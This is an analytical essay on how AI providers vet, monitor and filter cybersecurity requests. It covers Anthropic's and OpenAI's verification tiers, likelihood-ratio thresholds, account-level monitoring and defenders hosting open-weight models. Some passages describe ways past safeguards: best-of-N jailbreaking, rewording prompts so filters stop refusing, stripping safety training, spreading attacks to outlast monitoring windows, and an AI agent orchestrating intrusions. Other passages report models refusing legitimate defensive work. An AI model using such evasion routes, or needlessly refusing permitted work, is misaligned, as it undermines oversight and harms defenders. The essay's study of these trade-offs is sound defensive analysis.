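Checkable context is a fact about the job that someone other than the user can confirm. For example, a signed scope of work lists the systems a tester may attack and the dates of the test, and the client can confirm the signature. The AI company can also give the user a code, which the user can publish in a web domain's public records or add in a file to a software repository to prove control of it. These tests show control but not ownership, so an intruder with administrator rights could pass them too. This is a particular problem when the system has just been hacked.

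Verifying identity is useful because attackers should be rarer among people who have passed the check, and because those people have something to lose. OpenAI requires organisations in its programme to cover third parties' claims arising from misuse of their access, and removes the usual limits on their liability. However, a verified identity doesn't show what the person is working on today.

For the incident responder with the encoded script, identity is the more useful evidence, because the request involves no target system that the responder could prove control of, and the script belongs to the criminal.

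### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic divided its programme into three tiers in October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work covered | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
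| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, applicants also describe their security work, and organisations attest to basic account security. The account security requirements become stricter on 15 December to reduce the risk of stolen accounts.

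Red Team Access requires evidence of skill and authority. An in-house team must document its organisation's security programme, name its leader and supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

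All three tiers include Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Vetted individuals can now use the successors to Mythos 5 on an ordinary paid plan, whereas in June only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier scheme for restricted Mythos access, move to Specialized Access, and Anthropic says they don't need new approval for current models.

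No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference or anything with a stated malicious purpose. When Cycode, a software security company, joined the programme, it listed ransomware code and mass data theft among the uses that verification did not unlock. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may block work that a user's tier allows.

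Approval normally covers only security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs a second approval, usually as a managed service. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and clients may see only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. This affects a good deal of forensic work, because victims often hire outside specialists.

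Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. It makes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, but only for internal use.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two tiers introduced in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models at the time. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it.

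OpenAI says an individual who applies for Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device used at sign-in. An organisation describes its work and security capabilities, and the person who submits its application to OpenAI has to pass a government ID check. OpenAI reviews each request but gives no target time for a decision. WWT says some applicants to the two companies' programmes report approval within a business day.

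The tiers unlock different models.

| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

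A vetted individual therefore has to choose between an older model that refuses less and the newest model with the same safeguards the public gets. The older model has much the same drawback as a fallback, though the user at least knows about it in advance. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, went first to a small number of approved customers.

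Neither tier removes every safeguard. OpenAI says it may still block a request that looks offensive, abusive or too ambiguous. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, and members can't use Daybreak in products or services for their own customers. OpenAI runs a separate programme for partners who do security work for others.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to one request depended on the user's level of access. The user asked for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary account, either the system flagged the chat or the model declined and offered defensive help. For a vetted account, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live address, GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted account, but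 the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built a program to do it.

Vetting makes less difference when the main model itself refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as requests to chain exploits or get around a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
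| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue switches off the system-level safeguards, so the classifiers can't have blocked the 98% of requests that Sol still didn't complete. OpenAI attributes such refusals to the model itself and trained a separate model to reduce them. The test covers offensive techniques, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with reading logs or decoding malware.

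### How vetting changes the threshold

Vetting works mainly by lowering the base rate. In the earlier example, where 1 request in 10,000 was malicious and a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking was a likelihood ratio of about 10. If vetting cuts the malicious share to 1 in 1,000,000, the threshold becomes 999,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 1,000, so the evidence from a request's content must be about 100 times as strong to justify a block.

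The table applies this to two likelihood ratios from the earlier examples, 12 for a request from the shared pool and 950 for a flag from a good classifier. The last row assumes that a miss does ten times as much harm, because vetted users get a stronger model.

| Malicious share | Miss relative to false block | Threshold | Pool request (12) | Flagged request (950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times as bad | 10 | Block | Block |
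| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as bad | 1,000 | Answer | Answer |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 times as bad | 100 | Answer | Block |

In the second row, no flag from that classifier justifies a block. The third row shows why a company might require more proof before giving users access to more dangerous capabilities, as both programmes do.

A malicious share of 1 in 1,000,000 is hard to reach, because attackers have more reason to apply than most of the public. Suppose 10,000 professionals and 50 attackers apply, and after vetting the company accepts 90% of the professionals and 1% of the attackers. It admits 9,000 professionals and, on average, half an attacker. If everyone admitted sends the same number of requests, about 1 request in 18,000 is malicious, not much better than the 1 in 10,000 among the public. To reach 1 in 1,000,000, the company would have to accept no more than about one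 attacker in 5,600.

But even this mediocre vetting would justify answering pool requests, because it also changes the comparison group. Among malware analysts like the one in the earlier example, a pool request is slight evidence of innocence.

Vetting also affects people who stay outside the programme. Suppose vetted accounts send 30,000 of the 50,000 legitimate pool requests in the earlier set of a million, and no attackers pass vetting. Pool requests then fall from 5% to about 2% of the remaining legitimate traffic, and the likelihood ratio of a pool request from an unvetted account rises from 12 to about 29. Blocking the pool for unvetted users becomes easier to justify, because the number of false blocks per attack stopped falls from about 833 to about 333. A professional who can't or won't apply is therefore worse off than before the programme.

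The share of vetted users who are malicious is unknown. In April, OpenAI said it planned to expand its programme to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". The programme pages of OpenAI and Anthropic don't give the number of applicants refused or of approved accounts caught misusing their access. OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect vetting to stop all misuse, and Anthropic has said it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process, which suggests that it had approved some of them without a proper check.

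### Account trust signals

A company can also judge accounts without asking anyone to apply. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company's work to reduce wrongful blocks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". The article doesn't name the signals, but plausible ones are the age of the account, a record of normal payments or a company email address.

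Such signals are much weaker than a passport check, but a borderline request may not need strong evidence. The pool request's ratio of 12 is just above the public threshold of 10. If a signal is twice as common among legitimate users as among attackers, it lowers the ratio to 6, and the company should answer. The same signal would lower a ratio of 950 to 475, which is still far above 10.

Trust signals save users paperwork, but a user who doesn't know which signals count can't correct a mistake. The signals may also not work for a responder who opens a new account in an emergency, because the account has no record.

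### Who the programmes leave out

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that the strongest tools go to companies with security budgets, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies use get no head start. These maintainers also have to deal with the flaws that other people's automated tools find.

The objection is strongest for GPT-6 Cyber. It is weaker for the lower tiers, where both companies accept individuals, including, in Anthropic's case, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. OpenAI said in April that its programme offering free security scanning had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. Another reply, from OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, is that approved partners can use the models on behalf of customers, including for incident response.

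These replies don't help a freelance penetration tester, who can't apply for either company's exploit-development tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply to Anthropic only if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services and employs at least two certified testers. It also needs either a client reference or a recent redacted contract or report. A hobbyist learning to analyse malware can apply for the lower tiers, but only with a paid plan and, at OpenAI, a hardware key.

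Access can also depend on location, since Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which could include firms that do forensic work for the police. These rules may keep capabilities from being passed on, but they also leave honest responders in excluded countries with weaker tools against the same attackers.

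### Identity documents and stored data

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one with a simple fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over an ID or passport, and losing any exemption from data retention. They finished the job with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

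Anthropic says nobody needs verification to patch a known flaw, so the block was probably a mistake by its own rules. Sending such a user to the verification programme puts the burden of the classifier's error on the user. The engineer also wanted to test public exploits against the product, and verification is the intended route for that.

Retention is a bigger problem for incident responders. The evidence they upload may contain customers' personal data and working passwords, and a contract or privacy law may forbid them to leave copies with another company. The reply is that a company that keeps nothing will find it hard to investigate a suspicious account, and that without later checks, vetting would depend entirely on the first decision.

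The companies have begun to look for compromises. An earlier version of Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Now some can join, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI allows GPT-6 Cyber in projects with zero data retention if the customer sets up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

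### Approval during a live incident

Approval can come within hours. According to AppSec Santa (2026), Claude blocked a researcher one morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. But even the two-day target for approval is long during an incident. According to WWT, the intruder at Hugging Face moved through the company's systems over a single weekend.

An outside firm with no existing approval waits about two days for Defense Access and then about a week for permission to work for clients. If it uses Claude through a cloud provider, it gets access to Mythos about five business days after the first approval. An administrator may also have to enable access for the right people, and an organisation that Anthropic rejects has to wait seven days before reapplying.

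WWT recommends that every company that defends software have at least one verified account before it needs one. This is sensible for a company with security staff, but a small business without any may not learn that such programmes exist until someone has broken in. Its best option then is to hire a firm that already has approval.

### Permission for each target

Even perfect vetting of people would not prevent all misuse, because an honest professional can attack the wrong system and a dishonest one can pass the check. Approval also covers people nobody has vetted individually. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, whatever their job, while Red Team Access covers only members of the team named in the application. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that admission by a vendor doesn't make a business ready to use the vendor's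 model.

OpenAI acknowledged in its May post that it needs to be surer of users' identities, their targets and their permission to test those targets before it can widen access. Its programme checks identity but relies largely on the user's promise about targets. In the React example, the published request for a live test included an address but no evidence that the user had permission to attack it.

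OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should keep the model out of neighbouring networks during a test, but because the researcher sets the scope, the training can't establish whether the researcher had permission to run the test. A company could partly address this by also asking for context it can check, such as a code the client publishes on the domain before the test begins. This would add some delay for each new target, which is less of a problem for a planned penetration test than for an emergency.

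Most forensic requests don't need this extra step. Decoding a criminal's script or sorting a server's logs doesn't touch anyone else's system, and a responder who rebuilds an exploit can run it on a private copy. The main uncertainty in this work is whether the person asking is a defender, and identity checks can at least partly resolve that. But an exploit that works on the copy may also work on other people's servers, so the company still has to trust the responder not to misuse it afterwards.

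## The view that behaviour over time should decide

Vetting happens before the work starts, so it can't show what a responder later does with a rebuilt exploit. To find out, the company has to keep monitoring use and judge whole sessions and accounts as well as single requests.

The case for judging behaviour over time starts with the sequence of steps in an attack. An intruder looks for a way in, breaks in, collects passwords, moves to other machines and copies data out. An administrator or a tester might take any one of these steps in ordinary work, but far fewer people have an innocent reason to take all of them, in that order, against a single company's network. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials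 from one session to the next. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can't connect a password taken in one session with a login in another.

Some misuse cannot be detected from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that one version gets through. A thief who uses a company's stolen access key may send only requests that look normal. In that case, only the change from the account's usual pattern reveals the theft.

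### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an account sends a series of requests, each of which an attacker is twice as likely to send as a legitimate user is. If the requests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

| Requests | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.16% |
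| 10 | 1,024 | 9.3% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 62% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

One such request is almost no evidence that the user is an attacker, but fourteen make it more likely than not. Given the harms assumed earlier, a block is worthwhile above a ratio of about 10, so the company should already refuse the fourth request. Suspending the account would harm an innocent user much more, so the company should wait longer, until the ratio is higher.

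The estimate of fourteen requests is too low, because real accounts also send ordinary requests, which count in the user's favour. Suppose 40% of an attacker's requests are suspicious, compared with 20% of a legitimate user's. A suspicious request still doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, but an ordinary one multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. It then takes roughly 90 requests for an attacker's odds to reach even. A legitimate user's odds tend to fall, because they send about four ordinary requests for every suspicious one, and three are more than enough to cancel it.

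Adding up evidence in this way also protects heavy users. A classifier that judges requests one at a time will sooner or later flag nearly everyone. But if a company suspends an account only once its combined ratio reaches 10,000, a legitimate account has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever being suspended, however many requests it sends. This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability. Among a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, the company would wrongly suspend at most about 100. The guarantee holds only if the company gets the ratios right, which is difficult when requests are correlated.

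### When the requests are correlated

A responder who spends a day on one piece of malware may send fourteen suspicious requests, all for the same reason. Once the company has seen the first, the other thirteen are largely predictable, so they add little evidence about whether the user is an attacker.

The next table shows how quickly correlation weakens the evidence. It assumes that each request gets a score, that the scores follow bell curves of the same shape for attackers and legitimate users, and that any two requests from the same account have the same correlation ρ. Fourteen requests then provide as much evidence as 14 ÷ (1 + 13ρ) independent ones.

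| Correlation | Equivalent independent requests | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16,384 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | about 360 | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | about 15 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.02% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 cuts the probability from 62% to about 1 in 700. More requests don't help much. At that correlation, an endless series of them provides only as much evidence as five independent requests, so the likelihood ratio never gets above 32.

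A system that multiplied the ratios as if the requests were independent would treat this user as a probable attacker. This mistake would mainly affect people who do long stretches of similar work, such as incident responders. The Beam classifier's false alarms tended to cluster in the same sessions, which suggests that the problem is real. To avoid it, a company would have to use the sessions of legitimate security staff to estimate how correlated requests are, or count each investigation as one piece of evidence.

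A company learns most from requests that differ from each other. Ten questions about one script may all have the same innocent explanation, but a question about a script followed by a login to someone else's server is harder to explain innocently.

### Waiting before acting

Intrusion detection researchers have studied when to act on a signal. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, start from the base-rate problem and propose waiting-time policies, under which the operator delays acting on a signal to see what the user does next.

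They set this up as a stochastic dynamic programme, a method for choosing a series of actions when each choice affects what can happen later, and derived the optimal time to wait. Because the optimal policy is often hard to apply, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy that doesn't plan far ahead. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than Bayes policies and m-strike policies, two kinds of rule often used in practice.

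An m-strike policy acts after a fixed number of signals, so it mostly measures how much people use the service. Assuming independent errors and the 0.1% false positive rate used earlier, a legitimate user who sends 200 requests a week has a more than 99% chance of losing the account under a rule of three strikes a year. For someone who sends ten a week, the chance is under 2%. A policy that considers the time between signals can treat three flags in an hour differently from three in a year.

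Hammar and Stadler (2021) later treated the same decision as an optimal stopping problem, where "stopping" means blocking access to a network's gateway. The best policy can then be expressed as a threshold, which makes it much simpler to use. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) shows that even with perfect detectors, responding early, at the intermediate stages of an intrusion, can be worse in the long run than occasionally resetting the system, depending on how the attack develops and how well the responses work.

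That last result doesn't carry over well to AI companies. The owner of a hacked server can reset it and take away what the intruder has gained, but an AI company can't take back an exploit its model has already written. Waiting is therefore riskier for the company, at least when one answer to a request could do serious damage.

### What Anthropic found in banned accounts

The most detailed public evidence on attackers' behaviour comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 observations from summaries of each account's activity and matched them to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

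They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES, which adds three parts: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They chose addition because multiplying would give a score of zero whenever one part was missing. One of their examples is an inexperienced user with no malicious intent who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit. Anthropic would still want to know about that case. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves, not the probability that the user is an attacker.

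The most common activities were poor indicators of risk. Malware development appeared in 67% of the accounts and hiding or scrambling files in 65%, and defence evasion as a whole was about as common among the lowest-risk actors as among the highest-risk ones. An account's risk score correlated only weakly with the number of techniques used (0.27) and with technical skill (0.28).

Lateral movement, moving from one machine to others on the same network, was the strongest marker. The 54 accounts that used AI for it scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But only 6.5% of accounts did this, so a monitor that relied on it would miss nearly all the others.

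The clearest support for looking at sequences is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that split its work into harmless-looking parts. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones, so counting suspicious requests would not have singled it out. It still got the maximum score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to orchestration. The attackers had connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration testing tools and let it carry out one stage after another, making decisions along the way.

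Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and activation probes to cover techniques associated with high scores. Guru and colleagues say it is also developing signals for patterns missing from ATT&CK, such as long chains of steps with no human involved, the AI choosing where to go next in a network, and attack tools connected directly to the model.

This evidence compares attackers only with other attackers. A likelihood ratio also needs figures for legitimate users, and the study has none because every account in it was banned. Penetration testers move between machines too, and defenders increasingly run agents that work through many steps alone. Lateral movement may separate a dangerous criminal from a petty one but not either of them from a tester. The sample also contains only people Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that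 more capable attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being seen.

The markers may also become less useful over time. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Guru and colleagues expect work inside live networks to become normal for attackers of all kinds, so it will no longer distinguish the worst attackers from the rest.

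### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and its rival

Watching an account over time means storing what it sends. Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. The company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that it did so because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations.

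CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 and which has been open to eligible customers as a public beta since 23 November.

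With this system, prompts and answers stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring checks a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including offensive cyber work and stolen credentials. When it finds a pattern, it sends the customer what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, a record that contains no prompts or answers. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud service get the same safeguards, but Amazon or Google runs them.

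This arrangement can help the AI company learn whether a flag was right, which it seldom does with the classifiers described earlier. A bank's security team can look up whether a colleague had an open incident that day or permission to run a test. If the team shares what it finds, Anthropic gets a label from someone who knows who sent the requests and why, and it could use such labels to estimate how often its monitoring is wrong.

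It also brings back Axelsson's problem, because someone has to read each Safety Case. If 99 cases in 100 turn out to be authorised work, the staff may stop looking carefully. Sending flags to the customer works when the culprit is a thief, a rogue employee or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker.

OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also sends some information to OpenAI. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the system in August. It looks for patterns across related interactions in storage that the customer controls or holds the keys to. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the activity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can appeal by choosing to share the evidence. Because OpenAI is also notified, a customer who is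 carrying out an attack can't just ignore the alert, but OpenAI has to decide whether to act against an innocent customer without seeing the evidence.

For most other customers of its API, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content its classifiers flag. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* quotes the company as saying that, for ChatGPT, it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI gave the example of a request to modify code, which could be innocent or abusive depending on its context.

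The argument that monitoring over time should work is good, and the banned accounts show that there is misuse to detect. But neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August one gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so how often monitoring flags the wrong people is unknown.

### Help given before the alarm

The obvious objection is that evidence takes time to build up, and the attacker gets answers in the meantime. In the example above, the attacker had sent about 90 requests by the time the odds were even. In Anthropic's test of exploit building, Fable 5's classifier took 27 turns on average to flag a run. The strongest marker in Guru and colleagues' data, movement between machines, also comes late, because the attacker has already broken in by then.

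How much this matters depends on when the model provides the help an attacker needs. If it spends 26 turns reading code and would write the exploit at turn 40, a flag at turn 27 is early enough to prevent that. If it wrote the exploit at turn 10, the flag is too late to prevent it but can still lead to a ban and perhaps a warning to the victim.

A company can judge both requests and accounts by using an account's record to set the threshold for its next request. An account with a ratio of 5 needs only a further ratio of 2 to reach the blocking threshold of 10, while an account with a long innocent record might need 100. The company then refuses the most dangerous requests at once and waits for more evidence before suspending the account. This doesn't stop an attacker who needs a single answer and asks for it from a new account, so the company still has to judge content.

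### Privacy and the length of the window

Both companies designed their systems to answer the objection that monitoring conflicts with zero-retention contracts. The systems mostly resolve that conflict for large organisations, which can store the data themselves. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but the customer pays for storage and data transfer.

The remedy has limits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the monitoring window, and that someone could spread an attack out to outlast it. A longer window would catch slower attacks but require keeping more data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges such systems still face.

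Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. It therefore accepted some months without monitoring those customers, though it had called that monitoring necessary. They may be low-risk because they are mostly established businesses, but attackers have reason to steal such businesses' credentials, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's main reasons for monitoring.

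Individuals benefit less from these systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer plans, and Anthropic's is for organisations. A freelance malware analyst has no security team to clear a false alarm and no private storage arrangement for a client's evidence.

### When a responder replays the intrusion

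Responders who repeat an attack are a harder case for the behavioural view. To find out what an intruder could reach, or to test whether a new detection rule works, a responder copies the hacked system and repeats the intruder's steps in order. The responder's account then shows a break-in, stolen passwords and movement between machines.

More data doesn't solve this. The ratio of 2 in the first table compared attackers with legitimate users in general. If attackers are instead compared with responders who are replaying an intrusion, the ratio for each step may be close to 1. If it were exactly 1, the combined ratio after fourteen steps would still be 1.

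One reply is that the replay is only part of the record. A responder has usually spent hours on logs beforehand and writes detection rules and a report afterwards, while an intruder goes on to the next target. This difference should help with accounts that have a long history, but less with one opened during the emergency. The target is an uncertain clue. A test copy normally has private network addresses, but so do the machines inside a victim's network, and a command may look the same in both.

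Someone who knows about the replay could also clear the alarm, as happens when Anthropic sends flags to the customer. That works for a responder with an employer and a security team, and it doesn't interrupt the work, because the new safeguards don't change how the model behaves. But the request classifiers may still block the responder in the middle of the replay.

For that, the company needs to know who the user is. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic already combines the two kinds of evidence by offering its Cyber Verification Program only to customers who have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The identity check gives a reason to allow the replay, and the monitoring gives some chance of noticing if the same steps are later used against a system that isn't a copy.

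## The view that defenders should run models whose filters they control

Under content rules, vetting and monitoring, the AI company decides what help a responder may have. In an August 2026 article for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, David Bianco argues that the defending organisation should decide instead, by running a model whose filters it controls.

### The argument from asymmetry

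Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden that provider filters place on defenders. If a model refuses to decode a piece of malware, the analyst has to do it by hand, which gives the intruder more time in a live incident. Attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, have far fewer restrictions than the hosted Western ones. Anyone who wants even fewer can remove a model's safety training.

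Bianco thinks the penalty was worth accepting while hosted models were far ahead of open-weight ones. Since then, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and the newest hosted models, such as Fable, have tighter filters. Hugging Face was able to switch to GLM-5.2 when a hosted model refused to help investigate a break-in at the company, but few other organisations have the skills to do that in an emergency.

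Bianco's remedy is "operational sovereignty", which means the organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. The organisation would still have safeguards but would set them itself, and a provider's policy change couldn't suddenly disrupt its work.

The base-rate analysis supports this argument in a way Bianco doesn't mention. An employer knows who its analysts are, which servers it owns and whether there is an open incident, all of which an AI company has to guess or verify. With this much evidence beyond the content of a request, the employer can safely allow requests that a public service might have to block. But this only works if the organisation is honest, because a criminal who hosts a model also controls its filters.

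### Four arrangements and their costs

Bianco describes four ways to get this control.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware or a dedicated private cloud | No outside party can refuse a request | Processors that can take months to obtain, a large initial outlay and specialist staff |
| Rented hosting, where a provider runs a model the customer chooses | Similar control without the hardware | Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring back filters and data-sharing concerns |
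| Automatic rerouting of refused requests to a model the defender controls | The best hosted model for most work, and an answer to the rest | Two systems to maintain, which may interpret the same request differently |
| One model shared by a whole industry | Members split the cost and set the rules | Members have to agree on the rules, and may all need the model at once |

Rerouting works like Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8, except that the defender picks the second model. The provider still receives each request first, so a client's confidential evidence leaves the defender's own systems. Refused requests could also count against the account if the provider monitors behaviour over time.

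Bianco calls the shared model the most speculative option. It would build on the industry groups that already exchange threat information. An attack on one bank might leave the others' capacity free, but if every bank were attacked at once, demand would be heaviest just when delays would do the most harm.

Whoever runs the model also has to secure it. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports guidance that organisations should verify where a model came from before they test it, and add their own safety controls. One ready-made control is Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A security team could write rules that allow malware analysis but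 stop an agent from contacting outside machines.

Prompt injection, in which text inside a file gives the model instructions, is a particular worry for incident responders because an intruder wrote much of what they upload. The security company F5 scored models on resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks in July 2026. GLM-5.2 got 46.58 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 93.08. The score combines the two, but a defender may not mind that a model is easy to talk out of a refusal, and would mind very much if a criminal's script could redirect the investigation. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against such hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

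### What security vendors did in 2026

A company that can't host a model may be able to buy a product from a vendor that does. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing vendors towards products that can switch between models. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July, has proposed a design that keeps a customer's security data and rules separate from the model, so that another model can take over when one refuses a request.

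In a lab exercise, engineers at ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, asked AI agents to investigate an attack on a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most completed the job after the engineers described the attack as odd network behaviour and set out the steps, but one major model still refused. The engineers lost time because the filters reacted to wording, and an attacker could also have reworded a request.

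Other vendors had different reasons. Palo Alto Networks found in its own tests that no single model detected more than 40% of vulnerabilities and that the models found surprisingly different ones, which would be a reason to use several models even if none of them ever refused.

CrowdStrike chose open models mainly for cost and results. According to Alspach (2026), in *Open Models, Harnesses Key To Making AI-Powered Security ‘Sustainable’*, the company launched SafeMind in September, with one model for attack and one for defence, both built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. The two models continuously attack and protect a digital replica of the customer's systems. Chris Ebley of Blackwood, a CrowdStrike partner, warned that start-ups relying on premium hosted models could run out of money as their usage grew. CrowdStrike still lets customers use closed models alongside its own.

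Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument. Its research group published Bianco's article, and the same month the company released Antares, its own open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities. These products give Bianco only part of what he wants, because the vendor, not the customer, usually chooses the model and its limits.

### Which models attackers use

The argument depends on attackers being less burdened by filters than defenders are. Bianco says that state-sponsored groups banned from hosted services moved to models they run themselves, but the best public evidence shows many attackers still using hosted models.

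Three weeks before Bianco's article, colleagues at Talos published *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a study of prompt logs from attackers' own machines. It found that filters gave little protection and that most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. One attacker did abandon a filtered model for an uncensored one, which completed the task. In another case, a model objected only after the attacker had already built the tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the models as mostly closed.

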